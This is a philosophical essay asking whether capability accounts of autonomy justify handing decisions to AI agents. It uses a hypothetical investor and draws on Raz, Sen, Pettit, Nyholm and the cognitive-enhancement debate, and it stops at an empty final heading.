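# Capability accounts of autonomy and whether they justify delegating decisions to AI

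## How treating autonomy as an ability leads to an argument for delegation

Personal autonomy is the condition of governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and in antiquity it described cities that made their own laws. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, it came to prominence in philosophy with Immanuel Kant, who used it to mean the capacity of a rational will to give itself the moral law. Philosophers today use "personal autonomy" more broadly, applying it to a person's work, money, marriage and medical treatment as much as to her moral duties. Doctors respect it when they ask for consent, and opponents of paternalism appeal to it when a government tries to protect adults from their own choices.

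Many philosophers hold that autonomy requires certain abilities or real opportunities, because someone who cannot weigh reasons, keep to a decision or carry it out does not govern her life, however clear she is about what she wants. A capability account of autonomy is any account on which being autonomous consists partly in having such abilities or opportunities, so that gaining them can make a person more autonomous. If such an account is right and an AI system decides better than a person does, she might become more autonomous by letting it decide for her.

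### An AI agent and a savings account

Suppose that Nadia has been saving for fifteen years. She wants to stop working at sixty and have enough money left to help her brother, and she refuses to own tobacco shares. But when prices fall, she panics and sells, then buys back later at a higher price. She then gives control of the account to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The agent follows her wishes and holds her investments when prices fall. Five years later, retiring at sixty is within her reach, which it never was while she did the trading.

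Carina Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?*, describes a similar case that doesn't involve a machine. Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks her friend John to do the grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. Nobody has forced her to ask him, or to eat what he brings back. Prunkl concludes that Sarah has not given up her autonomy, and that delegating is compatible with autonomy as long as the person does it voluntarily and with informed consent. Prunkl thinks the same reasoning applies to AI almost unchanged. If so, Nadia need not have lost any autonomy by handing over her account. Whether she has gained any is harder to say, because it depends on what autonomy is.

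### Competence and authenticity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into two groups. The competence condition covers abilities such as rational thought and self-control, as well as freedom from systematic self-deception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds resolve, calmness and a good memory to these. The authenticity condition requires that a person's motives be their own.

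Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin gave the most influential account of what makes a motive one's own. People have higher-order desires, which are desires about their other desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. On this account, the craving is not part of her authentic self, and she is not autonomous with respect to smoking as long as she cannot change the habit. Frankfurt also requires that the higher-order desire be about what actually moves her to act. Nadia's urge to sell in a falling market looks much like the craving, because she wishes she did not have it but acts on it anyway. The AI agent keeps the urge from affecting her investments, which now follow the desires she endorses.

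Critics reply that manipulation or oppression can shape higher-order desires as easily as other desires, and that testing those desires against still higher ones leads to an infinite regress. Some philosophers, including Bernard Berofsky, avoid these problems by defining autonomy as a set of competences, chiefly the capacity to choose rationally and respond to reasons. Even this account, which seems the most favorable to delegation because it treats autonomy purely as ability, includes critical reflection among the required competences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. An agent that trades for Nadia does not do that reflecting for her.

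Prunkl divides autonomy differently, into authenticity and agency. Agency is the effective capacity to make choices, enact them and take charge of important parts of one's life, and it requires freedoms and meaningful options as well as skill. AI can strengthen authenticity by helping people think through a complicated decision or correct a bias, and it can weaken authenticity by showing them manipulative content tailored to them. She argues that the effect depends on how people design and use a system, not on how independently it runs.

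### Ability as one condition among three

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part-author of her own life. In *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (2000), Davradou and Wood summarise the three conditions Raz considers necessary for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, or freedom from coercion and manipulation by others.

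Raz illustrates the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, stipulates that nobody pushed or tricked him, so he is there only through bad luck. His mind works well and no one is interfering with him, but he has nothing worth choosing between, so he cannot lead his life on his own terms. Raz insists that independence is separate from the other two conditions because it concerns how people stand towards one another. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* goes further and calls his whole account deeply relational.

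Nadia's case can go wrong in the same ways. Her bank might offer an agent that chooses between two nearly identical funds, so she would have an excellent manager but no real options. Or the bank might build the agent to steer her towards its own products and hide the alternatives. She would then be under the bank's influence, even if her returns were good.

### What "capability" means

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum gave the word "capability" a technical sense. They wanted to assess how well people's lives go without looking only at income or satisfaction. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished or having a job. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. A person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but the one who fasts could have eaten.

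Nussbaum also distinguishes internal capabilities, a person's own developed abilities, from combined capabilities, which are those abilities together with the outside conditions in which she can use them. Delegation can increase a person's combined capability without increasing her internal capability. For example, an agent can give Nadia a real opportunity to retire at sixty without teaching her anything about investment.

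Capability accounts of autonomy therefore differ in what they count as ability. Four kinds recur in the debate:

- Reasoning ability: a person is more autonomous the better she reasons about what to believe and do, a view that Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu apply to cognitive enhancement.
- Efficacy: autonomy is the ability to decide, plan and act in ways that help one achieve one's goals, a definition that van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Design for Human Autonomy*, take from the literature on designing technology around human values.
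- Effective power: what counts, in a phrase of Sen's, is getting the result one would have chosen, because one would have chosen it, whoever makes the choice.
- Socially supported competence: a person can be autonomous through abilities that she has only with the help of other people or institutions.

### Four degrees of handing over

Nadia can give the agent more or less control. It may just advise her, reporting that her fees are high and leaving her to decide whether to move the money. It may execute a choice she has already made, such as buying a particular fund on the first of every month. She may give it standing authority to buy and sell without asking, until she withdraws that authority. Or she may transfer the authority irrevocably, for instance by putting the money in a trust that the agent runs and that she cannot dissolve. Advice is decision support. Nadia still makes the decision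 in both of the first two cases, so delegation proper starts with standing authority.

In practice, the boundaries blur. If Nadia approves every recommendation without reading it, the agent has something close to standing authority, whatever her account settings. An instruction to "buy something cheap and diversified" leaves most of the choice to whoever carries it out. It can also be unclear who is able to revoke a delegation. Prunkl discusses Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls's "decide-to-delegate" model, under which humans should be free to choose which decisions they delegate and to reverse that choice. She observes that "humans" might mean users, operators or citizens, and that the requirements for design and governance differ greatly depending on which is meant. If the bank can switch the agent off and Nadia cannot, a human still has control, but Nadia does not, even though her savings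 are at stake.

### The argument for delegation

With these distinctions in place, the inference runs as follows.

1. Autonomy consists partly in the ability to reason about one's choices, act on them and get what one values.
2. Other things being equal, a person who gains in that ability gains in autonomy.
3. An AI system can make certain decisions better than she can, by the standard of her own values.
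4. When she hands those decisions to the system, her ability grows.
5. Therefore, handing those decisions to the system makes her more autonomous.

Few philosophers defend every step of the argument. Most who accept its opening claim about ability have said nothing in favour of handing decisions to machines, and Prunkl's defence of delegation shows only that a person can delegate without losing her autonomy. The argument is still appealing. The Tech Policy Press commentary *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* considers whether people should delegate only impersonal decisions. If there is a correct answer about which job is ideal for someone, and an AI finds it more reliably than she does, it seems absurd to ignore that answer merely because the decision is personal.

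That reasoning assumes there is a correct answer, but there may not be one. Raz holds that many worthwhile options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equal either. As Floyd explains in *Raz on practical reason and political morality*, reason then rules out some options but leaves several, and the person chooses among these by her tastes and the goals she already has. Wall considers choosing among such options one of the main ways people realise autonomy. So the claim that an AI decides better is strongest where Nadia's aims already determine what counts as success, as with fees and the timing of trades, and much weaker for the question of whether to retire at sixty.

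Even if autonomy requires some ability, more ability may not bring more autonomy. A driver needs adequate eyesight to hold a licence, but exceptional eyesight does not make her more licensed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between basic and ideal autonomy. Basic autonomy is a status that most adults have and that protects them from unchecked paternalism, while ideal autonomy is a goal that perhaps nobody fully reaches. Nadia had basic autonomy when she was losing money, and the agent cannot give her more of it. The argument must therefore be about autonomy that comes in degrees, and even then it can fail at four points.

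### Where the argument can fail

Nadia knows no more about investment than before, so the ability that has grown may be the agent's rather than hers. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, use "functional autonomy" for a system's capacity to operate without outside control, which even a robot vacuum cleaner has. Human autonomy also requires the capacity to assess reasons and refuse irrational impulses. Improving the agent's functional autonomy does not in itself improve Nadia's human autonomy. A defender of delegation can answer that what people are able to do includes what they can do with tools and helpers: a villager who buys a car can now get to the hospital, though she is no stronger. This answer works on an efficacy account and for Nussbaum's combined capabilities, but it fails if the relevant ability is reasoning, because Nadia reasons about money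 as she did before.

Having an ability also differs from using it. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, a chapter on algorithms and self-government, adopts Joel Feinberg's distinction between the capacity to govern oneself and the actual condition of doing so. A hostage keeps the capacity but does not govern her life. Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that a person who never exercises a developed capacity for self-determination lacks part of what autonomy is, even if everyone around her respects the capacity. Taken strictly, this would make all delegation objectionable, including Sarah's groceries, which is too strong because nobody exercises every capacity she has. The chapter offers a way to avoid this problem by distinguishing local autonomy, over a particular area of life, from global autonomy, over life as a whole. Nadia can stop trading and still run her life. If she also hands over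 her choice of work, home and friends, the local losses add up to a global one, but there is no obvious point at which they begin to do so.

Even if Nadia has an ability of her own and uses it, that may not be enough for autonomy. Wall imagines a person with exemplary psychological capacities who is still subject to another's will, because somebody manipulates how he exercises them. On relational accounts, which tie autonomy to a person's social position, good returns on her savings would not make Nadia autonomous if the company behind the agent could redirect her money at will. Raz's conditions lead to the same result more directly, since more of one condition does not make up for the absence of another.

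Finally, the gain may not last. Nadia was already poor at managing money, and without practice she may get worse both at that and at noticing when the agent starts to do badly. Dependence is not in itself an objection. Prunkl points out that people already depend on electricity and on one another, and holds that what matters is whether a dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. But Wall argues that to live autonomously, a person has to keep making her own decisions about how to live. He rejects the view that she need only have chosen her life autonomously at the start, even if it leaves her no choices afterwards, because a freely chosen life of subjection still brings a large loss of later autonomy. He still allows people to bind themselves, since binding commitments are an important way to shape their lives. An egalitarian marriage, for example, closes off options but leaves both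 partners with enough. An irrevocable trust over part of Nadia's savings might do the same, but an irrevocable transfer of all her major decisions would not.

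## Cognitive enhancement: does better reasoning make a person more autonomous?

Work on the ethics of cognitive enhancement includes a well-developed defence of the claim that a person who gains in ability also gains in autonomy. Cognitive enhancement is the improvement of memory, attention, reasoning and other mental capacities, usually in healthy people. It is ordinarily done through education, and more controversially through drugs or changes to an embryo's genes. In *Autonomy and Enhancement*, Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) argue that better reasoning generally makes people more autonomous. They do not discuss AI or recommend handing decisions to anyone else, but the argument for delegation needs a premise like theirs.

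### Habermas's objection to designing children

Schaefer and colleagues were answering critics of genetic enhancement, especially the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas objects to parents using genetic means to choose a child's traits. A child can argue with her upbringing and later reject it, but she cannot argue with a decision her parents made about her genes before she was born. Habermas fears that she will be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life. He makes an exception for preventing grave illness, because parents can reasonably presume that the child would agree to it.

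Schaefer and colleagues reply that if autonomy is what matters, parents who improve a child's reasoning give her more of it, because she will be better able to notice and question what has influenced her and to resist her parents' plans for her. They think parents can presume her consent to this as safely as her consent to good health. They also point out that adults send young children to school without asking them, a practice Habermas accepts. They give a similar reply to Dena Davis, who holds that choosing a child's traits can violate the child's right to an open future. They argue that better reasoning opens many more options than it closes.

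All of these replies assume that improving someone's reasoning makes her more autonomous.

### Reasoning as common ground

Philosophers disagree so deeply about autonomy that an argument resting on any one theory will leave most of them unmoved. Schaefer and colleagues therefore look for an overlapping consensus, a feature that supporters of rival theories can all accept as contributing to autonomy. They compare the debate about well-being, in which philosophers dispute what well-being is but can still agree that deep personal relationships promote it. For autonomy, the shared feature they find is reasoning ability, which they divide into three parts:

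- Logical competence is the ability to draw correct conclusions from premises.
- Comprehension is understanding one's situation, which includes avoiding false beliefs.
- Critical analysis is the ability to evaluate claims and evidence, including one's own reasons and values.

They argue that several theories of autonomy require reasoning. On Frankfurt's theory, an addict who wants to be rid of her craving has to notice that the two desires conflict, understand which matters more to her, and compare ways of quitting. Theories that define autonomy as competence require a person to understand her options and weigh their consequences. Robert Young holds that an autonomous life has a unified plan, and making one takes an accurate picture of one's life and a good deal of organisation. Comprehension is especially important because a person who misunderstands an option does not really choose it.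 If someone who loves sunshine moves to England because she believes it has a pleasant climate, her choice isn't based on what is best for her.

In outline, the argument is:

1. The main theories of autonomy differ, but on each of them reasoning ability contributes to autonomy.
2. So improving a person's reasoning will generally make her more autonomous, whichever theory is correct.
3. Some forms of cognitive enhancement improve reasoning.
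4. Therefore, those forms generally make people more autonomous.

Schaefer and colleagues claim only that better reasoning "generally" makes a person more autonomous. They deny that reasoning is sufficient for autonomy, and they accept that more of it can sometimes do harm. A person might deliberate so much that she never decides anything, though they reply that knowing when to stop is part of reasoning well. A person whose basic beliefs are false might use better reasoning to build a more elaborate set of false beliefs. They also use Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test, which asks whether a change in the opposite direction would be an improvement. Hardly anyone thinks that the general population would become more autonomous by reasoning worse, so most people probably don't already reason more than is best for their autonomy.

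### Manipulation, deception and conformity

Schaefer and colleagues also argue from examples, for readers who are not persuaded by this survey of theories. Brainwashing, psychological manipulation, deception and lack of self-awareness are standard examples of what reduces autonomy, and all four affect reasoning. Brainwashers and manipulators change people's beliefs and desires by non-rational means. Deceivers give people false premises to reason from. People who lack self-awareness cannot take proper account of their own desires and interests. If these things reduce autonomy by impairing reasoning, stronger reasoning should protect it.

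Some of the evidence comes from experiments on conformity. In 1951 Solomon Asch showed that people will give obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines when those around them do. Studies published between 1955 and 1960 found that more intelligent participants conformed less. Schaefer and colleagues infer that cognitive enhancement would help people to think independently, though they know of no similar studies on deception. The inference is weak, because a correlation between intelligence and independence does not show that raising someone's intelligence would make her more independent. Pömsl and Orsolya Friedrich also object that these studies are old and point out that plenty of intelligent people conformed under the Nazis, in a critique reprinted in Pömsl's *Autonomie und neue biomedizinische Technologien* (2021).

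### Whether autonomy has a threshold

Some philosophers think that reasoning matters to autonomy only up to a threshold, as eyesight does to driving. Schaefer and colleagues reply that lifting someone over the threshold would still enhance her autonomy. But most adults are already above any plausible threshold, so few would become more autonomous this way. Schaefer and colleagues therefore add that a threshold view implausibly implies that very few lies or manipulations reduce anyone's autonomy, since most victims remain above the threshold. A defender of the threshold could say that a lie violates the victim's autonomy without reducing it. They answer that enhancement would then still be worth having as a way of preventing violations.

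Pömsl and Friedrich side with the threshold view. Following Joel Feinberg, they hold that more intelligence above the threshold may not add to autonomy, because a cleverer person is no better qualified to live by her own values. They also doubt that drugs or genetic changes could bring many people up to the threshold. Those below it are mostly infants, people in a coma, and people with dementia, severe intellectual disability or serious mental illness, and a drug that sharpens attention would do little for them.

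The point about lies is a good one, but it supports less than Schaefer and colleagues need. If Nadia's bank hides a fund's fees from her, she is less autonomous in choosing that fund, even though she can reason as well as ever. Telling her the fees would restore her autonomy in that choice. So a person above the threshold can be more autonomous in one decision than in another, but it does not follow that greater intelligence would make her more autonomous.

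### The Munich critique

Pömsl and Friedrich object mainly to Schaefer and colleagues' method, which they call philosophical isolationism. They argue that Schaefer and colleagues take one element out of each theory and ignore its role there. Reasoning might contribute to autonomy on every theory even if, on some of them, more reasoning does not bring more autonomy.

Pömsl and Friedrich's best example is Frankfurt's unwilling addict. She already knows that her desires conflict and which of them she wants to win. She lacks control over the craving, and a better argument for quitting would not give her that control. Pömsl and Friedrich observe that many people who can explain their difficulties well still cannot overcome them, and may need the kind of emotional insight that psychotherapy offers. The same applies to Nadia's panic selling.

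They also think that Schaefer and colleagues misread Habermas. Habermas objects that parents who design a child put her in an unequal relation to themselves, because they made a decision about her that she could never discuss with them. The child's later cleverness does not remove this inequality, and neither does his exception for grave illness, so that exception can't be extended to improvements in reasoning. Relational theories of autonomy raise a further difficulty, since they require that other people not control or manipulate a person, and better reasoning does not guarantee that.

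Most of this critique is compatible with Schaefer and colleagues' modest claim that improving reasoning will generally increase autonomy, and Pömsl and Friedrich agree that reasoning is important to self-determination. But the critique weakens any general rule that more ability means more autonomy. Whether a particular improvement makes someone more autonomous depends on what they lacked, and Nadia lacks self-control.

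### Efficacy as a condition of autonomy

Two earlier writers on autonomy enhancement, Niklas Juth and Neil Levy, had a broader view of the abilities involved. According to Schaefer and colleagues, both treat efficacy, the ability to achieve one's goals, as a necessary condition of autonomy. Juth also requires authenticity. Levy, writing about cognitive biases, prefers changing people's surroundings to changing their brains. A person who wants to drink less may find it easier if shops stop selling alcohol late at night. Levy argues that such a restriction can enhance her autonomy because it helps her achieve something she already wanted, even though her reasoning has not improved.

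Schaefer and colleagues reject the efficacy condition. They say that none of the mainstream theories they survey contains it, and that those theories distinguish autonomy from instrumental rationality, which is skill in finding means to one's ends. They also see the condition as partly external, because whether a person can carry out her goals depends partly on the world around her. Their position is appealing. If a woman campaigns for ten years against a motorway, knowing that she will probably lose, and does lose, she still seems to have governed her life as fully as any campaigner who won.

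However, their claim about mainstream theories can be disputed. Pömsl's dissertation, which reprints the Munich critique, also contains an article on brain-computer interfaces that he wrote with Friedrich, Eric Racine and others. That article lists three abilities that most accounts of autonomy treat as essential, and one is the ability to ensure that one's intended actions are effectively realised.

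Part of the disagreement may arise because "efficacy" is a broad term. The addict decides to stop but does not, though nobody prevents her, while the campaigner does everything she decided to do and fails to get the result. Under Frankfurt's theory, the addict's failure is already a lack of autonomy, so efficacy in this narrow sense, close to self-control, is quite mainstream. Only a more demanding theory would imply that the campaigner lacked autonomy because the government built the road.

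If autonomy is efficacy in the broad sense, which is close to Sen's effective power, Nadia's better prospect of retiring at sixty already makes her more autonomous. If autonomy depends on reasoning instead, a defender of delegation still has to show that the agent's reasoning counts as Nadia's.

The narrow sense of efficacy gives delegation much less support. People often control themselves by arranging their surroundings, as when a drinker puts a time lock on the drinks cabinet. Nadia could use the agent like that, by telling it to hold her investments for five years whatever the market does. The agent would help her keep to her decision, but it would only be carrying out a choice she had already made, so she would not have delegated anything in the proper sense. To justify letting it decide what to buy and when to sell, the defender needs the broad sense of efficacy, which Schaefer and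 colleagues have the better reasons for rejecting.

### From the drug to the delegate

Suppose a drug improved Nadia's reasoning and helped her control her panic. When prices fall, she recognises her fear, compares the fall with earlier ones, and keeps her shares. Real drugs may fall short of this. Pömsl and Friedrich cite a 2015 survey that found little promise in Ritalin, modafinil and similar drugs for healthy people who are not short of sleep. They also cite research suggesting that a drug may improve working memory while impairing long-term memory. But the imagined drug is useful as a thought experiment because it could give Nadia the same returns as the AI agent by improving her own reasoning.

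The drug and the agent differ in who does the reasoning while the help lasts. On the drug, Nadia does it herself. She can explain why she held on, and she can use the same ability when she takes out a mortgage or considers a new job. With the agent, the software does the reasoning, and she would sell in a panic tomorrow if she had the account back. This difference doesn't depend on the drug having a lasting effect, because a drug wears off and someone who stops taking it may be back where she started.

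Sven Nyholm, a philosopher at the same Munich university, illustrates this with an example. In March 2016, DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. A DeepMind employee sat at the board and placed the stones where AlphaGo recommended. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, Nyholm asks whether this man had acquired the ability to beat Lee Sedol. He supposes that the man barely understood Go and received the moves through a hidden earpiece. Onlookers would then think they were watching the best player in the world. Nyholm thinks that the man behaves as if he were cognitively enhanced, but that it is much less plausible to say he has been. He calls technologies that have this effect "quasi-enhancements".

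Nyholm compares two tests for telling enhancement from imitation. The first is only whether the technology enables a person to act in ways that are good or have good effects. The man at the board and Nadia both pass easily, but Nyholm suspects that this test focuses too much on outward behaviour. He prefers the second test, which is whether the person can justifiably take credit for what she does. Credit usually requires effort, talent, sacrifice or some other excellence, and following a program's recommendations shows none of these.

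He allows an exception where the AI is so closely involved in a person's thinking that it counts as part of her mind, as the extended mind thesis holds. But even philosophers sympathetic to that thesis, such as Karina Vold and David Chalmers, find it less plausible the more independently the AI works. This is a problem for the argument for delegation, because Nadia uses the agent so that she does not have to think about her investments, and an AI that works without her is the kind least likely to be extending her mind.

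Nyholm is writing about intelligence, though, and credit is an imperfect guide to autonomy. A patient deserves no credit for her doctor's diagnosis, but she can still govern her own treatment by understanding the diagnosis and deciding what to do about it. Nadia might deserve credit for choosing the agent carefully, reading its terms and forbidding tobacco shares. Nyholm's distinction therefore shows that the agent has not made her a better investor, but not that she has lost control of her life by using it.

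Replying to Schaefer and colleagues in *Autonomy and the limits of cognitive enhancement*, Lewis (2020) draws a distinction that fits this question better, separating the capacity for autonomy from its exercise and its achievement. Lewis argues that direct interventions in cognition can enhance some dimensions of autonomy but not others. A drug that sharpened Nadia's reasoning would add to her capacity, but she would still have to use that capacity, and even then she might not succeed in governing her life. The agent adds nothing to her capacity. She exercises it when she chooses the agent and sets the limits, but not over the trades themselves. Achieving her goals is also different from achieving autonomy, since a person can reach every goal she has because a generous uncle arranges it all. The argument for delegation gains much of its appeal from treating the two as the same.

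*Enhancement, Autonomy, and the Limits of Beneficence* (2026), a reply to Schaefer and colleagues, makes the related charge that they reduce the value of autonomy to that of beneficence, the promotion of a person's well-being. It argues that genetically enhancing a child's cognition may improve her life but cannot make her more autonomous, and that it violates her autonomy because she never consented. The objection about consent does not apply to Nadia, who chose the agent herself. The charge of reducing autonomy to beneficence does apply, and it is harder to answer for the agent than for the drug. Larger savings are plainly good for her, but anyone who says they also make her more autonomous has to explain how without citing that benefit again.

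### What the reasoning account supports

Schaefer and colleagues come close to ruling out an argument from enhancement to delegation. When they discuss theories that stress competence and independence of mind, they connect autonomy with the ability to "engage directly with some problem, rather than rely on the perspective of others". They also consider the worry that, if intelligent people are more autonomous, others might be entitled to decide for the less intelligent. They reply that the remedy for low autonomy is generally to help people decide more autonomously, not to decide for them. This reply concerns paternalism, which Nadia does not face, so it is not an argument against her hiring an agent. But they do not treat good decisions made on someone's behalf as an increase in that person's autonomy.

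Their account does support some uses of AI. Nadia could ask a system to show her how much her past panics cost, explain why two similar funds charge different fees, or find the weak point in her plan to retire at sixty. If she follows the explanations, this decision support improves her comprehension and critical analysis, and she still makes the decisions herself. The case-based argument supports slightly more than this. If preventing deception protects autonomy, then a program that blocks fraudulent investment offers protects Nadia's autonomy, even though she reasons no better than before. Such a program does part of her evaluating for her, so she has to be able to trust it not to block legitimate offers too.

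A defender of delegation might argue that it can improve Nadia's reasoning indirectly. Leaving the trading to the agent gives her time and peace of mind, which she could use to think about whether she wants to retire at all. She may reason better about that larger question because she is no longer occupied with trades. The argument is reasonable and fits the distinction between local and global autonomy. But the gain depends on how she uses the time, and she may lose skill at managing money in the meantime.

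In a footnote, Schaefer and colleagues mention people who might value a life without complex choices "even if it is not very autonomous". They answer that better reasoning would still help such people work out how to simplify their lives. Delegating to an AI could be a very good way to do that, and Nadia might choose it after careful thought, for reasons entirely her own. On their account, the thinking behind her choice would count toward her autonomy, but the simpler life that followed might still be less autonomous.

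## The unconscious patient: freedom without direct control

A patient makes it known that she does not want a certain treatment, then loses consciousness. Her doctors think that withholding the treatment will reduce her chances of recovery, but they withhold it because that is what she wanted. Amartya Sen used a case like this in a 1983 paper on liberty, and Philip Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001) discusses it in defending Sen's view of freedom. The patient chooses nothing while unconscious, and other people decide what happens to her body. Sen holds that they have still served her liberty, and he concludes that "to see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate".

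If Sen is right, a person can be free in a matter that somebody else decides. Nadia might then be freer with the AI agent running her savings than she was without it.

### Control and effective power

Sen came to this view through social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining individual preferences into a collective decision. In 1970 he proved that no rule for combining preferences can always give a consistent ranking while meeting three modest demands. The rule must work whatever people's preferences are, rank one outcome above another whenever everybody prefers the first, and, for at least two people, follow each person's own preference on some matter in their personal sphere.

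The proof set off a dispute about the word "decisive". On a narrow reading, a person is decisive between two options only if she makes the choice. A broader reading also counts her as decisive if what she would have chosen determines the outcome, whoever acts on it. The theorem holds on both readings, but Sen defended the broader one as the better account of liberty. Several critics, including Robert Nozick and Robert Sugden, thought he had mischaracterised liberty from the start. Sugden argued in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985) that Sen's 1983 defence of the theorem does not work.

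Sen (1985), in *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, the published version of his 1984 Dewey Lectures, named the two ideas control and effective power. *Concepts and Measures of Agency* (Alkire, 2008) sets out their definitions. Control is a person's ability to make the choices and direct the procedure herself, whether or not she gets the result she wants. Effective power is her ability to get the results she would have chosen, because she would have chosen them, whoever makes the choice.

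Control and effective power can each exist without the other. The unconscious patient has effective power over her treatment even though she has no control over it. The motorway campaigner controls her campaign but has no effective power over the road. Similarly, when Nadia did her own trading, she controlled every sale and purchase but still could not bring about the retirement she wanted.

### What effective power offers a defender of delegation

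Effective power helps the argument for delegation more than any other idea in the capability literature. A reasoning account leaves open how the agent's reasoning could count as Nadia's. Nussbaum's combined capabilities avoid that problem, but Nadia's opportunity to retire at sixty does not show whether her wishes or someone else's produced it. Effective power deals with both problems because it counts a result as an exercise of her freedom when the result depends on what she wants, no matter whose skill produced it.

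Sen does not draw this conclusion. He was writing about liberty and how to judge societies, so a defender of delegation who borrows from him has to add that this kind of freedom is part of autonomy. That claim is open to challenge, since Schaefer and colleagues reject efficacy in the broad sense as a condition of autonomy.

The patient's case also differs from the usual argument for using an AI agent, which is that the agent decides better. Her doctors believe they know better than she does what would be good for her, but they follow her wishes anyway. Sen's example supports delegating to an agent that is better than Nadia at getting what she wants, but not to one that is better at working out what she ought to want.

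### Getting a result because one wants it

Pettit says the patient has "decisive preference", as opposed to decisive choice. He insists that a person's preference is decisive only if she gets the result because she prefers it, so that if she preferred something else, she would get that instead. It isn't enough for her preference to be satisfied, even routinely.

Suppose Nadia can put her savings into shares or government bonds, and can choose between two agents to invest them. The first buys whichever she prefers. The second always buys shares, because its designers are convinced that shares are best for savers. Nadia happens to want shares.

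| What Nadia prefers | What the first agent buys | What the second agent buys |
|---|---|---|
| Shares (A) | Shares | Shares |
| Bonds (B) | Bonds | Shares |

As long as she wants shares, the two agents make the same purchases and send her the same statements. But only the first gives her effective power over where her money goes. With the second, she gets what she wants only because her taste happens to match the designers' opinion. The second agent fails a requirement that Pettit calls content-independence, which is that a preference must be decisive regardless of which option it is for.

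On this account, Nadia's freedom depends on the bottom row of the table, even though the situation it describes might never arise. Pettit's argument for this goes back to Isaiah Berlin. If getting what one happens to prefer were enough for freedom, a prisoner could make himself free by coming to prefer jail. The argument applies with more force to a delegate that can influence its user. The second agent could satisfy every customer by sending them articles about the dangers of bonds, but that would not give any of them power over their savings.

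Sen (1987) reaches a similar result from economics in *Freedom of Choice*. In standard consumer theory, a set of options is only as valuable as the best option in it. A consumer would therefore be no worse off if every option except the one she was going to choose disappeared. Sen objects that this fails to distinguish how much freedom she has from how much good it does her. She may still make the same purchase, but she has lost the freedom to make a different one.

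Pettit notes that content-independence comes in degrees, because one option can be easier to get than another. An agent that buys shares as soon as Nadia asks but requires five forms before it will buy bonds falls between the two in the table. He adds that a preference is not decisive if it prevails only while someone more powerful allows it, which is the problem of favour-dependence.

### What Nadia would have chosen

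Nadia's case fits the definition of effective power less neatly than the patient's. When prices fall, she wants to sell, so an agent that holds on to her shares is not doing what she would have chosen at that moment. Read literally, the definition implies that the agent has reduced her effective power.

Pettit partly answers this. He takes the preference that counts to be a disposition the person has now, and people can have preferences now about situations that have not yet arisen. On a calm day in March, Nadia can want her shares to be held through a crash in October, just as the patient can have a wish about her treatment before she needs it. But the patient has no second wish once she is unconscious, whereas Nadia will be awake in October and telling the agent to sell. Pettit mentions that both current statements and past instructions can guide a delegate, but does not rank them.

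Following Joel Feinberg, Begon (2015) adds in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* that for a choice to count, a person should make it without coercion, knowing the relevant facts, in a clear emotional state, without mistaken reasoning and after careful thought. A panicked order to sell fails at least two of these conditions.

The requirement is risky when a delegate applies it, though. An agent with authority to judge which of Nadia's instructions are clear-headed could set aside any it disagreed with, and it would then behave just like the agent that always buys shares. To remain content-independent, the test has to consider how she formed a preference and ignore what the preference is for. For example, the agent could hold any large order for three days and then carry it out if she repeated it. This would stop most orders made in panic but allow a considered decision to get out of shares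 altogether, even a bad one. The delay would apply equally when she was in a hurry to buy.

### Cohen's two objections

In a 1993 essay, the philosopher G. A. Cohen criticised Sen's vocabulary of "capability" and "achieving" as too athletic, because it suggests that a life goes well only to the extent that the person brings about its good features through her own choice and effort. Much of what goods do for people requires nothing of them. A baby gets nourishment from milk without exercising any real capability, and an adult can get it from a drip. Cohen coined the word "midfare" for everything that goods do for people, which comes between having the goods and getting any satisfaction from them. He thought capability was only one part of midfare.

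Cohen's other objection appears in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), a review of Sen's book *Inequality Reexamined*. There he accuses Sen of calling people free when they have merely had their wishes met. As Begon reports the argument, Cohen sees two values in the successful exercise of freedom: the world conforms to a person's will, and she makes it do so. He grants that the second sometimes matters little, but where it is missing altogether, he thinks the person has received a benefit that should not be called freedom.

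Sen's 1987 lecture discusses Sri Lanka, where the government introduced free or subsidised food in the 1940s and greatly expanded medical services, partly to tackle malaria. The death rate fell from 20.6 to 12.6 per thousand in that decade. By 1984 life expectancy was 70 years, against 54 in South Africa, where income per head was more than six times as high. Sen describes this as an increase in people's freedom to live long. He admits that life expectancy measures what people achieve and not how free they are, but he thinks it is a fair guide to freedom because nearly everyone who can live longer chooses to. On Cohen's view, a villager who no longer catches malaria because officials sprayed the marshes is much better off, but it is a stretch to call her freer for that reason.

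Begon points out that the two objections together create a dilemma for capability theorists. If freedom requires control, a theory built on freedom seems to leave out the villager's good health. If freedom does not require control, it means little more than getting what one wants. The second possibility is more serious for the argument for delegation. Nadia's larger savings are good on any view, but if the agent has only served her well, they are no evidence that she has become more autonomous.

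### Replies from Sen and Pettit

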